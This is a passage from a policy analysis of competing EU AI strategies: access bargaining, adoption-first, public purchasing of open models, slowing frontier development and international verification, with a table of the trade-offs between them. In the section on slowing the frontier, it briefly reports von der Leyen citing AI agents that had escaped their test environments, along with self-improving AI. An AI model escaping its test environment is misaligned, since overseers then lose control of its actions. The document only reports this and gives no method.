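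A coalition with South Korea and Japan would help the EU. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory and Japan makes chip-manufacturing equipment, so together with ASML they control much more of the supply chain than any of them does alone. But each member has its own security relationship with Washington and its own reasons to settle early.

Europe's leverage is credible enough to win better contracts, earlier access for bodies such as ENISA, and perhaps a promise of notice before access is cut off. It probably cannot guarantee access if the American government considers a model a security risk. Open models remain an imperfect fallback.

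### Adoption before development

*Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), from the economics think tank Bruegel, rejects the race to lead in frontier AI. It argues that the rules a developer follows matter more than its nationality, since a European company can also build a biased model. It adds that no lead at the frontier lasts long, because efficiency improves quickly and competitors can distil one another's models. It concludes that Europe would gain more by fitting AI into its factories and offices, often with models fine-tuned on small, specialised datasets.

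Bruegel would limit public investment in compute to what the economy needs to keep going if foreign supply fails. It favours open source in general, opposes "buy European" rules, and wants the EU to enforce its existing laws more strictly, perhaps through a body independent of the Commission.

Von der Leyen moved towards this position in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026. She said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, 2026). In 2025 she had called European AI essential to the continent's future independence.

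By early December, she was again emphasizing dependence. At a summit in Paris, she said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe must now invest where "the risks of dependency are the greatest", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Europe uses foreign models only where it can tolerate an interruption and pays for its own capacity elsewhere, but someone still has to decide which hospitals, ministries and factories belong in each group.

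The line will also move, because adoption creates dependence. A company that has reorganised its work around a foreign model cannot drop it as quickly as one that is only trying it out. In the hospital example in the previous section, a thousand groups needed at most 10,000 chips to run a replacement that summarised records. If staff came to rely on AI agents that used 100 times as many tokens, the same groups would need roughly 140,000 chips, more than the entire capacity of a large gigafactory of the minimum size. Bruegel's modest reserve of compute would have to grow with the adoption Bruegel recommends.

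The claim that leads are temporary has good support, since open models trail the best closed ones by about half a year. But American companies have repeatedly renewed their lead, and a bank's security team cares how far behind it is today. The lead could also start to grow in CFG's Takeoff scenario, where AI speeds up its own development.

One advantage of adoption is that Europe can start now. In 2024, 24% of companies in Denmark used AI, compared with 4% in Romania, and 41% of large EU companies did, compared with 11% of small ones. These differences are much larger than any clear gap with the United States, and closing them does not require a new model. Yet the Apply AI Strategy mobilises only about €1 billion for adoption, a tenth of the public money planned for gigafactories. According to WPXI, a Commission document of June 2026 warns that European businesses and public authorities will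 continue to rely on American AI providers.

Adoption could even strengthen the case for bargaining, because American companies will make few concessions to keep customers who hardly use their products. Dada similarly argues that rigid labour laws slow the adoption of new technology and so weaken Europe's market power.

### Open models on two tracks

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes two tracks, meant to secure the independence that open models offer while addressing their risks. One would make society more resilient to powerful models that Europe does not control, by monitoring AI incidents, sharing intelligence on threats and better protecting critical infrastructure. The other would use public purchasing to support European developers of open-weight models.

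CFG considers neither track sufficient alone. Europe would stay dependent if it had good defences but no models of its own. If it promoted open models without defences, one serious incident could discredit openness altogether, as accidents discredited nuclear power. That comparison is politically plausible, but the claim that neither track is sufficient alone again seems too absolute. Defences against AI-assisted attacks are worth having even if no European developer ever succeeds, because attackers can already download American and Chinese models.

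The purchasing track would draw on the roughly €2 trillion that EU public bodies spend on goods and services each year. Most of that goes to things like roads and medicines, but 0.1% would be €2 billion a year, a fifth of the €10 billion in public money planned for all the gigafactories. CFG would concentrate on cybersecurity, public services, smaller companies and research. AI factories would also give preference to applicants with open projects.

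It argues against making openness compulsory, because closed models will often be better and governments need tools that work. Mistral's models trail the leading American and Chinese ones by 6–12 months and cost more per token, according to CFG, so a strict preference would sometimes make public bodies pay more for weaker models.

Open weights also make it harder to steer money to the developer. If a ministry chooses a European open model, it can pay an American cloud company to run it, and the developer may earn nothing. To support the developer, buyers would have to purchase hosting, maintenance or adaptation from it. That would be compatible with the AI Act's open-source exemption as long as the support remained optional for users. The money would not necessarily produce more open models, since Mistral also sells closed ones.

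Bruegel's more fundamental objection is that preferential purchasing protects the favoured companies from competition, which could leave them weaker. CFG's answer is to support many developers instead of a single champion and to require a way out of every contract. It also suggests preferring products with published safety evaluations, which the market currently rewards very little.

CFG proposes the same release tiers that Özcan and colleagues described. It adds that regulators may find it easier to control specialised data than models. Someone fine-tuning a model for biological weapons needs suitable datasets, which are often harder to find than the model. Controlling data could work where a few laboratories hold it, but it offers little protection in cybersecurity, where code and descriptions of flaws are widely available.

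### Slowing the frontier

In the same September speech, von der Leyen called on the world to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks of their most advanced models. She cited self-improving AI and agents that had escaped their test environments, and said the heads of the most advanced companies themselves wanted to slow down. She also pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other partners, as Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

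The case for slowing AI development is that defenders, regulators and safety researchers are slower than developers. If new capabilities arrived half as often, ENISA could finish its tests and hospitals could install their updates before the next model appeared. Europe would also have more time to build data centres and train staff.

Europe is behind and would gain from a slower race, so American and Chinese officials may suspect its motives and dismiss the proposal. Some American politicians already argue that slowing down would give China an advantage. Within Europe, Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied the language of Anthropic's chief executive almost wholesale. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening its digital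 rules.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but told Soares and Jahangir he thought three things were still missing: clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a decision on what Europe will do if nobody can show that a system remains under human control. Without these, "pacing" involves no agreed speed limit or penalty for exceeding it.

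The EU can use the AI Act to restrict the models that companies sell in Europe. It has much less power over training runs in Texas or Inner Mongolia, and the dispute over the Act's research exemption shows how uncertain its authority is before a model is released. Restricting chip-making equipment would eventually slow everyone, but it has all the drawbacks described above.

If only closed developers paused, open models could catch up with the frontier in about half a year, judging by their recent lag. The most dangerous models would be no more dangerous than before, but they would then be available to everyone. An effective agreement would therefore have to include the main open-model developers, most of which are Chinese.

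CFG proposes a more realistic role for Europe as a host for verification. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's inspections, so independent auditors could examine both countries' models in secure European data centres and use special hardware to check how each side used its chips. The technology needs years of research, and both powers would have to agree to take part. But Europe could begin the research without anyone's permission, and the data centres would be useful for sensitive European models even if no agreement followed.

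### Where the strategies conflict

The table compares what each strategy would do.

| Strategy | Compute | Open-weight models | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single plan | Faster permits in special zones, and a high-security data centre that can serve as a reserve | Keep them available and pay for research on safeguards | AI-powered cyber defence, experts in government, tax reform |
| Guaranteed access | 15% of world compute by 2030, partly to help secure access | A fallback if access fails | AI threats in crisis plans, and an alliance on supply chains |
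| Adoption first | Enough to keep the economy going in a disruption | The general approach, without a preference for European suppliers | Stricter and more independent enforcement of existing laws |
| Two tracks | Preference for open projects at AI factories | Release in tiers, and public purchasing from European developers | Incident monitoring and protection of critical infrastructure |
| A slower frontier | European expansion continues | An agreement would have to include them to work | Joint evaluation, verification and early warning |

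**Public spending.** Schnitzer and colleagues want €100 billion for compute, while Bruegel wants compute only as an insurance policy. One percent of that €100 billion would be about 22 times the AI Office's €46 million, so cutting the building programme slightly could pay for far more testing. Governments may still find the larger sum easier to approve, because spending on data centres attracts private investors and creates visible projects, while spending on testing does neither.

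**Openness and control.** Public purchasing that favours open models encourages developers to publish their models, while tiered release would sometimes forbid it. The conflict is small today because European open models are well behind the frontier, but it would become serious if a European developer caught up. Bargaining for access could add to the conflict, since an American company that shares a powerful model will probably demand strict security and forbid customers to distil it into an open one.

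**European preference and open markets.** CFG's purchasing track conflicts with Bruegel's opposition to "buy European" rules. It could also weaken Europe's bargaining position, because American companies have less reason to make concessions when the European market is closing to them.

**Enforcement and access.** Slowing frontier AI development requires the Commission to be strict with the same companies that ENISA and European banks want early access from. Bruegel sees no dilemma and would apply the law evenly, whatever the effect on trade.

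**Speed and safeguards.** Eight large European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, formed a coalition in Paris in December and asked for lighter regulation instead of subsidies. Faster permits and fewer reporting duties would help them build, but evaluators and local communities need time to examine what the companies are building. Advocates of each strategy believe that time is short. Schnitzer and colleagues want decisions in 2026, the AI Office's experts think the next one to two years could be decisive, and Snabe's estimate is in the title of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). A data centre permit currently takes about 48 months, so new applications could provide little of the compute they want within those deadlines. Hiring evaluators, testing backup models and negotiating access could be done in that time.
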